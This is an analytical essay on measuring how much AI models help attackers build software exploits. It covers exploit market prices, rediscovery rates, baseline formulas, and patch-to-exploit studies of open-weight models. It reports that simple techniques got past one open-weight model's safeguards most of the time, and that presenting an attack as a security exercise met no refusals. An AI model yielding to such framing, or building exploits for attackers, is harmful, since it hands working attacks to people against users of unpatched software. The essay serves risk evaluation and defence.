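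In *Economic Factors of Vulnerability Trade and Exploitation*, Allodi (2017) studied exploit prices on one criminal market. Prices fell as exploits aged, but exploits for Adobe and Microsoft products held their value much longer than those for Oracle products. Allodi found no evidence that price depended on the flaw's official severity score. An evaluator therefore shouldn't use an exploit's price to judge how dangerous it is.

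Forum prices also don't account for the risk that an exploit is fake or doesn't work. Kaspersky, a Russian security company, counted 547 listings to buy or sell exploits between January 2023 and September 2024, with an average price of $100,000 for exploits that let an attacker run code remotely. EngineerIT's *Half of dark web exploit listings target zero-day vulnerabilities* adds that scams are common and that confirming whether the exploits work is hard. If half of the $30,000 exploits on a forum were fake, and buyers couldn't tell which, a working one would cost $60,000 on average.

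### Why list prices mislead

A few brokers publish what they will pay. In September 2019, Zerodium offered up to $2.5 million for an exploit that could take over an Android phone without any action by its owner. In 2023, the Russian broker Operation Zero raised its top offer for phone exploits to $20 million. According to press reports that Pesoli and colleagues cite, Crowdfense offered $5 million to $7 million for iPhone zero-days in 2024, and up to $3 million for Chrome zero-days.

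These are maximum offers for the most valuable products, usually chains of several exploits that take over a well-defended device. RAND's interviewees described much lower prices in 2017, with most exploits sold to governments costing $50,000 to $100,000 and very few reaching $1 million. RAND also cites a news report that the US government spent $25 million on exploits in 2013. That would have bought 250 to 500 exploits at the typical price, or three to five at Crowdfense's later iPhone price.

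List prices also serve as advertising, and some of RAND's interviewees thought that sellers and brokers often exaggerated them to influence the market. But one research firm told RAND that it charged three to five times what Zerodium listed, so an evaluator can't assume that list prices are always too high. An offer of $20 million may also find no seller, in which case it shows how much somebody wants the exploit but not that anybody has one.

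A list price is what the broker pays the researcher, which may differ a lot from what a customer pays the broker. If a broker buys the Larkfield exploit for $60,000 and sells ten copies for $10,000 each, it makes a profit of $40,000, and each customer pays a sixth of what the broker paid. A customer who wanted exclusive use would have to pay more than $60,000.

| Date | Product | Price | Type of figure |
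|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Most exploits sold to governments | $50,000–100,000 | Estimate from RAND's interviews |
| 2019 | Android takeover, Zerodium | Up to $2.5 million | Offer to researchers |
| First half of 2023 | Adobe Commerce exploit, criminal forum | $30,000 | Asking price |
| 2023 | Phone takeover, Operation Zero | Up to $20 million | Offer to researchers |
| 2024 | iPhone zero-day, Crowdfense | $5–7 million | Offer to researchers |
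| 2022–2025 | Eight exploits or components, bought by Operation Zero | $1.3 million in total | Money received |

### The Williams case

The sale in the last row of the table is public only because the seller went to prison. Peter Williams, an Australian who had worked for his country's signals intelligence agency, later became general manager of Trenchant, a unit of the American defence contractor L3Harris that develops hacking tools for the United States and its close allies. CyberScoop reports that he stole at least eight exploits or exploit components, which prosecutors said were restricted to use by the US government and its partners. He sold them to Operation Zero, a broker that claims to resell exploits to buyers outside NATO, including the Russian government, according to Uren (2025), in *Peter Williams, Ex-ASD, Pleads Guilty to Selling Eight Exploits to Russia*.

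Williams pleaded guilty in October 2025 to two counts of stealing trade secrets. In February 2026 a court in Washington sentenced him to 87 months in prison, and the US Treasury put sanctions on Operation Zero the same day.

The case produced three very different valuations of the same tools. Williams sold them for "up to $4m in cryptocurrency", according to an official statement quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Former Defense Contractor Boss Gets 7+ Years for Selling Zero Days*. *Inside the story of the US defense contractor who leaked hacking tools* (Franceschi-Bicchierai, 2026) reports that he received $1.3 million between 2022 and 2025. Trenchant put its loss at $35 million, according to ClearanceJobs' *U.S. Defense Contractor Faces 87 Months in Prison for Selling Secrets* (2026).

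Divided by eight, these figures come to about $500,000, $160,000 and $4.4 million per item. Staged payment probably explains part of the gap between the first two, since the Justice Department says the contracts promised an initial sum and periodic payments for continued support. Trenchant's figure may include lost future sales and the cost of replacing the tools. Some of the items were only components, so a complete attack could have cost the broker more than $160,000. Williams was also selling stolen goods in secret, which likely weakened his bargaining position. His lawyer said he had chosen the products "least likely to create harm". Zetter's *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything* describes his defence in detail.

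For an evaluator, the theft matters at least as much as the price. In 2023 she might reasonably have assumed that only the United States and its allies had Trenchant's tools. By then, customers of Operation Zero may have had some of them too, so their baseline would have been higher than she thought. She still couldn't correct her estimate, because it is unclear which tools Williams sold.

### What an exploit costs to make

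RAND's study has better evidence on production costs. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart obtained data on 207 exploits, dating from 2002 to 2016, from a private research group they called BUSBY. After finding a flaw, BUSBY's researchers took a median of 22 days to build a working exploit, with a range of 1 to 955 days.

BUSBY hadn't recorded how long it took to find the flaws, so Ablon and Bogart asked other exploit developers and settled on an average of about a month. They assumed a salary of $150,000 and added 40 per cent for the employer's other costs, which comes to about $805 per working day. Finding the flaw takes 21.5 working days and building the exploit takes 15.7, so the labour costs about $30,000.

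RAND left out equipment, testing and failed searches, and the failed searches could be a large part of the cost. If only one month-long search in three finds a usable flaw, the developer pays for three searches per exploit and the labour cost rises to about $64,000, which is already within RAND's typical price range. A model that made every search succeed would then save about $34,000 per exploit, even if building the exploit took just as long.

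### How long a secret lasts

Ablon and Bogart estimated how long exploits stay secret, using 127 of BUSBY's exploits that had adequate dates. They counted an exploit as dead once an outsider had made its flaw public, with or without a patch. The average life was 6.9 years, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.4 to 8.8 years. A quarter of the exploits died within about 18 months and another quarter lasted more than 9.5 years. Many were still alive when the study ended, so the average depends partly on a statistical model of how long those would last.

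RAND found no type of flaw or software that reliably predicted a long life for an exploit. The nine exploits that relied on flaws bought from outside researchers had shorter lives than the rest, and those that died had lasted less than a year and a half on average. Nine is too few to draw much from, but the result would make sense if outside researchers had offered the same flaws to other buyers, or if their flaws were easier to find.

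RAND also estimated the rediscovery rate, the share of flaws in BUSBY's stockpile that outsiders found and disclosed. It was less than 1 per cent in a typical 90-day period, 5.8 per cent in a typical year and about 40 per cent over the full 14 years. A rediscovery rate quoted without its period is therefore hard to interpret.

In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) found higher rediscovery rates using a different kind of data. They examined more than 2,600 flaws reported to the developers of Chrome, Firefox, Android and OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. For all but OpenSSL, they included only flaws of high or critical severity. They counted a rediscovery when a second, independent party reported the same flaw.

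| Study | Flaws | Who counts as the second finder | Rediscovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | A private group's exploits | An outsider who made the flaw public | 5.8% in a typical year |
| Herr and colleagues | 1,798 in Chrome | A second party who reported it | 10.8% |
| Herr and colleagues | 352 in Android | A second party who reported it | 21.9% |
| Herr and colleagues | 57 in OpenSSL | A second party credited with it | About 3.5% |

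Part of the difference comes from how RAND calculated its yearly rate. Its lifetime model assumes a constant yearly risk of exposure. With an average life of 6.9 years, that implies about 13.5 per cent a year, more than twice the 5.8 per cent rate and higher than the Chrome rate. The 5.8 per cent is a median across years, and it is a share of a larger group that includes exploits of uncertain status and flaws that vendors had removed by chance while rewriting their code.

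Over shorter periods, the difference is too large to explain this way. Even a risk of 13.5 per cent a year is only about 3.5 per cent over 90 days, while Herr and colleagues found that a second party had reported 9.5 per cent of the Chrome flaws and 20.2 per cent of the Android flaws within three months. Bounty hunters often search the same popular products with similar tools, so they tend to find the same flaws. BUSBY wanted flaws it could exploit and keep, and may have looked in places that other people avoided.

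Both studies also miss some rediscoveries. Herr and colleagues could count second reports only until a flaw was patched, since people have little reason to report it after that. RAND couldn't count a second finder who also kept the flaw secret. Evaluators most want to know about these secret rediscoveries, because two hostile groups could hold the same zero-day for years without appearing in either dataset.

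Rediscovery is probably more common now that many people search with similar AI models. For example, Calif and OpenAI reported the same old PHP flaw on the same day. But one coincidence is weak evidence, and such coincidences happened before AI. Herr and colleagues note that Heartbleed, a serious flaw in OpenSSL, went unnoticed for years until two groups found it within days of each other in 2014.

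### Whether finding flaws makes people safer

Rediscovery rates also matter to an older argument about whether researchers should look for flaws at all. Eric Rescorla's *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (2005) argues that publishing a flaw nobody else would have found can do harm even if a patch exists, because many users are slow to update.

In simplified form, let D be the harm from attacks after a flaw becomes public, S the harm from secret attacks before that, and r the chance that an attacker eventually finds the flaw if the researcher says nothing. Disclosure costs D. Silence costs S + D, but only if an attacker finds the flaw, so disclosure reduces the expected harm when

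r × (S + D) > D.

To justify disclosure, the secret attacks would have to do more than 11.5 times as much harm as the public ones if r is 8 per cent, but only more than 1.5 times as much if r is 40 per cent. Rescorla saw little evidence that researchers were using up the supply of flaws, which suggested to him that r was very small and that finding flaws did little good.

Ozment (2005) replied with data on rediscovery. He counted the flaws in Microsoft's security bulletins from 2002 to 2004 that the company credited to more than one finder, and got a rate of just under 8 per cent. This probably underestimates r, because he could observe each flaw only until its patch came out, whereas an attacker has as long as the flaw survives.

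In his later dissertation, Ozment also presented evidence that people were finding flaws more slowly over time in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. This suggested that researchers could use up the supply after all. But Pesoli and colleagues note that Anthropic's Mythos Preview found long-lived flaws in OpenBSD in 2026. The rate may therefore have fallen because people were running out of flaws they knew how to find, not because few were left.

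In *Are Markets for Vulnerabilities Effective?* (2012), Sam Ransbotham, Sabyasachi Mitra and Jon Ramsey tested whether paying researchers to disclose flaws privately reduces attacks. Using two years of security alerts, they compared flaws disclosed through paid programmes with other flaws. Those disclosed through paid programmes had a lower risk of exploitation, a slower spread of attacks and fewer attempted attacks. In Rescorla's terms, such programmes may reduce D, which would make disclosure worthwhile at a lower r. But finders chose how to disclose their flaws, as in Mitra and Ransbotham's study of full disclosure, so some of the difference may come from the flaws themselves.

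Governments that hold zero-days face the same choice. US agencies use the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to tell the vendor about a flaw or keep it for intelligence and police work. The White House's 2017 charter for the process lists the likelihood of rediscovery as a consideration. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* argues that if rediscovery is rare enough and flaws last long enough, a process operating in good faith would rarely vote to disclose flaws from the NSA's stockpile.

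Nobody outside the government can check whether the flaws the NSA keeps secret resemble BUSBY's or Chrome's. The first version of *Taking Stock* suggested that up to a third of the zero-days detected in use each year might be rediscoveries of flaws the government had kept secret. Herr and colleagues removed the thought experiment behind that estimate from the revised version, and said they could make no strong claim about an intelligence agency's stock of flaws.

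The 2017 charter also allows agreements with suppliers to limit what the government may disclose. A broker can therefore sell an agency an exploit on terms that bar the agency from telling the software's vendor about the flaw. Even if every agency follows the rules, some purchased exploits will stay secret for as long as they remain useful.

### What AI has done to prices

Pesoli and colleagues explain why evaluators can't measure uplift by watching exploit prices fall. In their model, an exploit's price depends on its usefulness to the buyer, scarcity, exclusivity, legal risk and the available substitutes, while production cost only limits supply. AI can also make it very cheap to find possible flaws without making a reliable iPhone attack cheap. Pesoli and colleagues therefore decline to estimate broker prices from AI companies' reports of the flaws their models have found.

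AI could also reduce prices by helping defenders. Ellis argues that AI is shortening how long exploits keep their value. Suppose a buyer pays $100,000 for an exploit that lasts 17 months, or about $5,900 a month. If defenders using AI find the flaw after three months instead, a buyer who still values access at $5,900 a month will pay less than $18,000, even if AI hasn't helped anyone make exploits.

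Prices could just as well rise. A government that needs continuous access to a target would have to replace its exploits almost six times as often, which would increase demand. Better-defended software also takes longer to exploit. Pesoli and colleagues cite brokers and researchers who attributed the large price increases before 2024 to this.

There is little direct evidence about 2026. Google has changed its rewards for Android and Chrome flaws in response to AI, but it pays those rewards for useful reports rather than secret attacks. Brokers' actual sales in 2026 are still private. So we can't tell from changes in this year's list prices, or the lack of them, whether AI has given attackers uplift.

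### Using a price in an evaluation

Prices are most useful for attackers who could really buy. Suppose such an attacker can buy a suitable exploit for P, make one without the model for M, or make one with the model for A. Without the model he would choose the cheaper of the first two, so the model saves him

min(P, M) − A,

or nothing if A is higher. With a price of $60,000, a cost of $64,000 to make the exploit without the model and $10,000 with it, the saving is $50,000. If a broker also sells shared copies for $20,000, and a shared copy is good enough for him, the saving falls to $10,000.

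The saving can't exceed P, so a genuine purchase price is an upper bound on what the model is worth to this attacker for this exploit. The bound may be much too high, since he may have cheaper ways in. A criminal who wants access to a company doesn't care whether he gets it with a zero-day or a stolen password. The bound also covers only one exploit, so it leaves out any other products that the model makes worth attacking.

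P has to be a price that would get the attacker the right exploit in time. A broker's offer for iPhone exploits doesn't show whether anyone has one for Larkfield's server, and an exploit that takes two months to buy is no use for an attack planned for next week. An evaluator should record what the price covers, who could pay it, whether the sale is exclusive, and the date. If she can't find a plausible seller, she should leave the purchase out of the baseline.

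A low price can also understate the harm an exploit could do. Trend Micro's *How State Sponsored Actors Exploit Your Perimeter* compared Chinese, Western and Russian prices with the prizes at Pwn2Own, a hacking contest. It found that exploits for edge devices, such as the firewalls between a company's network and the internet, were cheap for the strategic access they give. A model that produced such an exploit might save a government little money but still enable serious attacks by people who couldn't have bought one.

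A novice can't buy an exploit. He doesn't have $60,000, brokers wouldn't deal with him, and on a criminal forum he couldn't tell a working exploit from a fake. His baseline is therefore the same whether the exploit costs $60,000 or $6 million. If a model gives him a working attack, his uplift is the increase in his chance of success. An evaluator has to measure that increase directly because he wouldn't have bought the exploit.

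## Estimating the baseline for one attacker on one date

A novice who can't buy an exploit may still find one online, or get an open-weight model to write one for him. To estimate his baseline, the evaluator lists the routes by which he could get a working exploit, estimates his chance of success by each, and combines the estimates. There are usually five routes to consider:

- exploit code that somebody has published
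- his own work from the patch or the advisory
- a purchase
- a leak from someone who knows the details
- a freely available AI model other than the one under test

For each route k, the evaluator needs p_k, the chance that the attacker would both get an exploit and make it work against the target by that route alone between the chosen date and the deadline. For example, if there is a 30 per cent chance that someone publishes exploit code in time, and a 50 per cent chance that this novice could then get it to work, p for public code is 0.30 × 0.50, or 0.15. Records of past exploits help estimate the chance of publication, but the chance of getting the code to work depends on the attacker.

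### Combining the routes

If the routes are independent, the attacker fails only when every one of them fails. His baseline is therefore

B = 1 − ∏(1 − p_k),

where ∏ means multiplying together the terms for all the routes.

This example uses a new, invented flaw in a mail server and counts days from the release of the patch. Success means breaking into one chosen unpatched server within a week. On day 3, a novice has a 0.15 chance of succeeding with public code, 0.01 through his own work and 0.10 with an open-weight model. The probability that all three fail is 0.85 × 0.99 × 0.90, or about 0.76, so his baseline is 0.24.

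Now suppose the model under test gives him an independent chance of 0.40. His chance of success rises to about 0.55, and the uplift is 0.30. If q is his chance of success with the tested model alone, the uplift is

U = q × (1 − B).

By day 60, somebody has published reliable exploit code, so the public route alone gives him 0.80 and the same model adds only 0.07. The table repeats the calculation for a skilled attacker. All the inputs are invented, and the results come from unrounded figures.

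| | Novice, day 3 | Novice, day 60 | Skilled, day 3 | Skilled, day 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public code | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.90 |
| Own work | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Purchase | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Leak | 0 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Open-weight model | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| **Baseline** | 0.24 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| Tested model alone | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Success with tested model | 0.55 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
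| **Uplift** | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.02 |

The skilled attacker gets more out of the tested model than the novice does, but his uplift is smaller because he would probably have succeeded anyway. That result depends heavily on the estimate for his own work. If that estimate were 0.20 on day 3 instead of 0.50, his uplift would be 0.23.

### When the routes overlap

In practice, routes are rarely independent, because a flaw that is easy for one person or model to exploit tends to be easy for others. Suppose half of all patches are easy to turn into an exploit and half are hard. For simplicity, the skilled attacker in this table has only two routes, his own work and an open-weight model, with the same average chances as before.

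| | Easy patch | Hard patch | True average | Formula applied to the averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own work | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.50 | |
| Open-weight model | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.30 | |
| **Baseline** | 0.96 | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Tested model alone | 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.60 | |
| **Uplift** | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.21 |

The formula overstates the baseline by ten points because it counts the open-weight model as another chance to succeed whenever the attacker's own work fails. But his own work mostly fails on hard patches, where the model fails too.

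The formula overstates the uplift as well as the baseline, even though an overstated baseline would normally make the uplift look too small. It overstates the uplift because the tested model also does best on easy patches, which the attacker could have exploited without it. The evaluator can avoid both errors by deciding what kind of flaw she has before estimating the routes, or by calculating each column separately and averaging the results.

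If she can't tell how strongly the routes overlap, she can still set limits on the baseline. It can't be lower than the probability of the best single route or higher than the sum of the probabilities of all the routes. For the novice on day 3, the baseline is between 0.15 and 0.26, so the overlap hardly matters. For the skilled attacker, the lower limit is 0.50, and the upper limit is the formula's 0.76 if his routes tend to succeed and fail together.

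The formula can also understate the baseline, because two routes that each fail alone may work together. For example, a novice might find published code that doesn't run and ask an open-weight model to repair it.

### How often public code is usable

The best evidence on published code comes from Dang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Usability of Vulnerability Proof-of-Concepts*. They collected 470,921 proof-of-concept reports from 13 platforms, matched them to the 234,982 CVE entries published by July 2024, and found at least one report for 21.1 per cent of the entries.

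Householder and colleagues' figure was about 4 per cent, but they were looking for exploit code. Dang and colleagues also counted written instructions and ordinary bug reports, and more than a third of their reports came from one bug tracker. However, fewer than a fifth of their reports carried a CVE number, so their matching must have missed some flaws that have a public proof of concept.

The reports typically lacked about 30 per cent of the components a reader needs, especially details of the test environment and of how to trigger the flaw. Eight security experts tried to reproduce 150 flaws from the reports alone and succeeded with 42, or 28 per cent. Combining several sources and using a language model to fill gaps and diagnose errors raised the success rate to 78.7 per cent.

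If those 150 flaws were typical, about 6 per cent of all catalogued flaws would have a public proof of concept that an expert can reproduce directly, and about 17 per cent would have one that works with extra help. A novice would do worse than the experts, and reproducing a flaw on your own test machine is easier than breaking into somebody else's server.

These results make it hard for an evaluator to separate "public code" from "freely available AI", because much of the value of an incomplete report now comes from what a model can do with it. The simplest solution is to treat the two as one route and estimate how often this attacker would succeed with the published material and the best model he can freely use.

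### Open-weight models and the patch gap

Working from the patch themselves was the most important route for skilled attackers in the mail-server example. Anthropic says a shortage of people who can reverse-engineer software has historically limited this kind of work. Its Claude Mythos Preview model built working exploits from 8 of 18 recent Firefox patches. It also used 21 patches to the Windows kernel, whose source code isn't public, to build 8 exploits that gave full control of a Windows machine. Few attackers could use Mythos Preview, so these results are more useful for estimating what a tested model might add than for estimating the baseline.

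Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, tested GLM-5.3, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in August and that anyone can download. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) describe using it to attack Firefox during the "patch gap", the time between a fix becoming public and reaching users. Larkfield's server had a patch gap of a week.

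Firefox is a good test case for withheld details because attackers can read its security fixes while the bug reports explaining them are still private. KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026) reports that Mozilla, Firefox's developer, still publishes security fixes before shipping them and describes them as ordinary improvements. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains that it usually keeps the detailed bug reports private for several months after the fix ships.

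The model received the Firefox version, a few simple tools and everything that was public on the day of release. The team told it to look for fixes that had not yet reached the stable version, and gave it no further help. It had to recognise which changes were about security, choose which flaws to exploit and build an attack. It succeeded if it produced a web page that could read a file on a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker without the visitor clicking on anything.

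GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing. The team allowed up to 48 hours, and the fastest attempt took 12 hours.

These results don't mean that a novice with $1,000 has a baseline of 1. Epoch designed the set-up to resemble an unsophisticated hacker with limited resources, but spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work, including preliminary tests and building a realistic offline environment. Anyone repeating the work would have to pay for some of that. A gang that spread the whole $100,000 over a year of weekly Firefox releases would pay about $2,000 extra per release, while a novice planning one attack would have to spend it all on that one.

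Six successes are also limited evidence of a high success rate. Even if all six tries had been independent, the true rate could be as low as 61 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. They weren't fully independent, because the attacks on the most recent versions all relied on the same additional, unpublished flaw. Those attacks therefore required more than reading the public fixes.

The same model failed against Google Chrome, although the team also spent about $100,000 on that attempt. Ament and colleagues don't consider this strong evidence that Chrome is safe, since better prompts or a stronger open-weight model might succeed. But the failure does show that an evaluator can't apply the Firefox result to every program.

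### How far behind the free models are

If an evaluator has no direct test of an open-weight model on her kind of target, she can look at what the best closed models could do some months earlier. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses Epoch's index of cyber benchmarks and finds that GLM-5.3 performs about as well as the best closed models did six to seven months before it. Lbath and colleagues estimated from twelve security benchmarks that the delay is about eight months. They also cite a US government assessment that put GLM-5.3 about four months behind the American frontier.

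*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time in simulated tests. The same techniques never worked on safeguarded Claude models. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but Epoch's experience was consistent with their finding. Its team presented the attack as a security exercise and met no refusals from any provider. An evaluator therefore shouldn't lower the estimate for this route much on the assumption that the free model will refuse.

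The delay matters because it gives defenders time to prepare, as the UK's AI Security Institute points out. After a release, defenders can weaken the open-weight route by fixing software, but nobody can close it by withdrawing the model.

### A fix, a rumour and ten minutes

Anil Madhavapeddy, a computer scientist at Cambridge, helps maintain the OCaml programming language and several libraries for it. *Just a rumour of a bug is enough* (Madhavapeddy, 2026) describes what happened in August 2026 when he fixed a flaw in cohttp, a library that OCaml programs use to send and answer web requests. The flaw was a path traversal, which can let a stranger read files outside the folder that a web server is supposed to share.

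He had received the report privately about a week earlier. Before examining the patch closely, he pointed an AI agent at the affected code and asked it to look into the general type of problem. Claude Fable refused. DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model, complied and found several related flaws. His agent then took less than a minute to build an exploit that worked on a server he ran.

He then posted the fix publicly so other developers could review it. These reviews normally take a few days, and he would have considered a release within a week or two reasonable. About ten minutes after he posted the fix, his own website began receiving requests that matched the pattern of the flaw. He concluded that automated systems were watching public repositories for security fixes.

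The timing is suggestive, but it doesn't prove that anyone had read his fix. Path traversal is an old and common flaw, and automated scanners constantly try it on web servers. To rule out coincidence, he would have needed to compare the requests with those from the days before, and ideally with those at similar sites that don't use cohttp. He also doesn't report that any of the requests succeeded.

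His experiment with the agent is better evidence, because he saw it from start to finish. It shows that an open-weight model could find flaws from a rough topic and build an exploit quickly. But the agent's search was also already narrowed to particular code, and its user was an expert who could tell whether the results made sense. Someone who had heard only that "an OCaml library has a bug" would have had much more code to search.

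### What a partial description still withholds

Disclosure practice is based on the assumption that an advisory can warn users without helping attackers much if it leaves out the trigger. Whether this is true depends on how much searching the advisory's description saves an attacker.

Suppose a program has 1,000 files and an AI agent can check each one for $10, so searching the whole program costs $10,000. An advisory that mentions a problem with how the program handles file names might narrow the search to 20 files. Checking those costs $200, so the advisory saves the attacker 98 per cent of the search cost even though it doesn't reveal what triggers the vulnerability.

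If checking a file costs ten cents instead, the attacker can search the whole program for $100 without any hint, so the advisory makes little difference. Hints are therefore most valuable to attackers when a full search is possible but expensive, which is probably the case today for a lot of large software.

A vague description can still withhold something important if finding the flaw isn't the hard part. The PHP2Shell flaws were public for days before anyone published an exploit that worked reliably on PHP's default setup, and GLM-5.3 couldn't attack Chrome even with the fixes available. But an advisory alone is sometimes enough to prompt an attack attempt. Madhavapeddy cites a flaw in marimo, a Python tool for data analysis, where the first attempt came nine hours after the advisory, although no proof of concept was public.

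For each withheld detail, an evaluator should write down what an attacker would still have to find and estimate how much effort that would take with the tools he has, rather than just recording the detail as "withheld". A missing trigger may stop a novice who has no AI, but a novice with an open-weight model may need only an evening to find it.

### What attackers are known to have done

All the tests so far show what people could do with AI if they tried. Evidence that criminals are trying comes from investigations, which mostly cover individual cases.

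In May 2026 Google reported the first zero-day exploit that it believes was developed with AI. The Next Web's *Google found the first AI-generated zero-day exploit* describes a script that bypassed two-factor authentication in a popular open-source system-management tool. The flaw was a mistaken assumption in the code about which users to trust. Ordinary scanners tend to miss such flaws because they don't cause crashes. A criminal group planned to use the exploit against many victims at once, but Google discovered it first and worked with the vendor on a fix.

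Google had high confidence that the group had used AI, partly because the script's textbook-style formatting, explanatory notes and invented severity score looked like a language model's work. A more careful group could have removed these signs in a few minutes, so investigators will miss some AI-built exploits.

Other attackers used AI on flaws already public. A North Korean group used thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse catalogued flaws and check proofs of concept. Chinese groups experimented with a collection of more than 85,000 old vulnerability cases, packaged so that a model could use them as examples while reading new code. In August, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that researchers at the security company Dream had found that an automated attack on Taiwan's government used open-source AI agents.

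These cases justify giving the AI route a value above zero for criminals and governments, but they don't show how large that value should be, because investigators see some of the successes and almost none of the failures. Ten groups known to have built exploits with AI would mean a success rate of 50 per cent if 20 groups tried, but 1 per cent if 1,000 did. An evaluator still has to rely on controlled tests and expert judgement to estimate the value.

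### Using expert judgement and ranges

Murray and colleagues, in a project led by the risk-management organisation SaferAI, combined data and judgement. They broke each of their nine attack scenarios into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. They estimated the baselines from threat-intelligence data and past cases. An expert in the relevant kind of attack then checked each baseline and suggested corrections.

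To estimate what AI adds, nine experts gave figures for one scenario, discussed their disagreements and then estimated again, following a version of the Delphi method. They disagreed much more about quantities, such as how many attacks would happen, than about probabilities. Language models used in place of experts gave similar probabilities to the humans, but often predicted less uplift in the quantities and expressed more certainty in their answers.

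SaferAI's baselines assume little or no use of AI, so an evaluator who wants today's baseline has to add the AI route herself. They also cover a type of attack over a year, while she needs an estimate for one flaw on one date. But she can handle uncertainty the way SaferAI did. Its experts gave a range for each input rather than a single number, and a Monte Carlo simulation drew values from those ranges many times to produce a range for the result.

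Suppose she puts the novice's chance of success on day 3 between 0.05 and 0.30 using public code, between 0 and 0.02 through his own work, and between 0.02 and 0.40 using the open-weight model. The lowest values give a baseline of 0.07, and the highest give 0.59. The estimates are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction unless the routes share a cause. If the computer draws each value independently and uniformly from its range, 90% of the baselines fall between 0.17 and 0.52.

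With the tested model's contribution still at 0.40, the uplift is then between 0.19 and 0.33. The average baseline is about 0.35, up from the original 0.24, because her ranges for the routes extend further above her original estimates than below them. Most of the spread comes from uncertainty about the open-weight model, so testing one on a similar flaw would improve the estimate more than another round of interviews about exploit brokers.

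### When to estimate again

An estimate needs a date because one event can make it wrong overnight. This table, again with invented numbers, starts with the novice on day 3 and changes one route at a time.

| Event | What changes | Baseline | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| A leak helps people write exploit code | Public code rises from 0.15 to 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| A developer releases a better open-weight model | Open-weight route rises from 0.10 to 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
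| Someone publishes a reliable exploit | Public code rises from 0.15 to 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.07 |

A patch also requires a new estimate. Both the tested model and an attacker working without it can read the patch, so the evaluator has to repeat the model test as well as the baseline. She should do this when the fix first appears in public code, which may be well before its official release.

Waiting for a CVE number could be even worse. *Just a rumour of a bug is enough* (Willison, 2026), a commentary on Madhavapeddy's post, quotes the maintainer of rclone, a file-copying program. He said his project had received about 20 security reports through GitHub in its first ten years and more than 40 in a single month of 2026. GitHub used to assign CVE numbers in two or three days but was now taking three to four weeks, so he was shipping fixes without them. During those weeks, a search of the CVE catalogue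 would miss flaws whose fixes were already public.

Some leaks help attackers more than others. The CVE numbers for the PHP2Shell flaws leaked with the wrong release time and severity score, which gave attackers little to work with. Calif's video was more useful because it helped people develop proofs of concept faster, according to the PHP Foundation's account, quoted in Willison (2026). An evaluator might have raised the estimate for the public-code route slightly after the CVE leak and a good deal more after the video.

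New open-weight models are easier to plan for, because developers often announce them in advance. When Epoch published its Firefox results on 29 October, Kimi K3.1 Pro was due within about a week, and early benchmarks suggested it might be better at this kind of work. An evaluator who had just set a baseline with GLM-5.3 would have needed to schedule a new test almost immediately.

Sometimes the new estimate should be lower. Epoch's most recent attacks relied on an unpublished flaw, which Epoch reported to Mozilla and Mozilla fixed in Firefox 159 on 27 October. Repeating those attacks on an updated browser would require finding another way past the same protections, so the open-weight route against Firefox probably became harder that day, at least until somebody found one.

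## Testing models with different amounts of information

To estimate a baseline, an evaluator often has to guess how far someone could get with only a patch, an advisory or a rumour. With an AI model, she can measure this by giving it the same flaw several times in fresh sessions, with more information each time, and comparing how often it succeeds. Keeping a piece of information secret protects users against attackers who have this model if the information greatly increases the model's success rate. If it makes no difference, secrecy mostly inconveniences defenders.

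For the flaw in Larkfield's file-transfer server, the tests might look like this.

| What the model gets | Who is in the same position |
|---|---|
| The source code | Anyone, during the embargo |
| The code and a hint about which feature is at fault | Someone who has heard a rumour |
| The code and the advisory | Someone who has read the announcement but not the patch |
| The code, the advisory and the patch | Anyone who looks, from day 47 |
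| All of this and the input that triggers the flaw | Anyone who finds the stranger's proof of concept, from day 61 |

Epoch's Firefox study tested only one such position, with the fixes public and the bug reports still private.

How much an item matters depends on what else the model has. If s(I) is the success rate with information I, the protection from withholding an item x is

s(I and x) − s(I).

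Suppose a model exploits 10 per cent of flaws from the code alone, 40 per cent with the advisory added, 70 per cent with the patch added and 72 per cent with both. Withholding the advisory lowers the model's success rate by 30 percentage points before the patch is public, but by only 2 points afterwards. A vendor that publishes a patch would therefore barely hinder this model by keeping the advisory vague.

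These differences don't measure uplift, because the attacker has the model in every test. Measuring uplift also requires results for people without the model, which trials with human participants are meant to provide. But the tests do show where a model gets stuck. If it fails even when given the trigger, it lacks the skill to build the attack, so keeping the trigger secret isn't what protects users.

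### Early results

Researchers were automatically turning patches into exploits long before language models. In *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation Is Possible* (2008), David Brumley and three colleagues described software that takes the old and new versions of a program and generates an attack on the old one. It succeeded for five Microsoft programs, using patches from Windows Update. They warned that when patches go out gradually, the first people to receive one can attack those still waiting.

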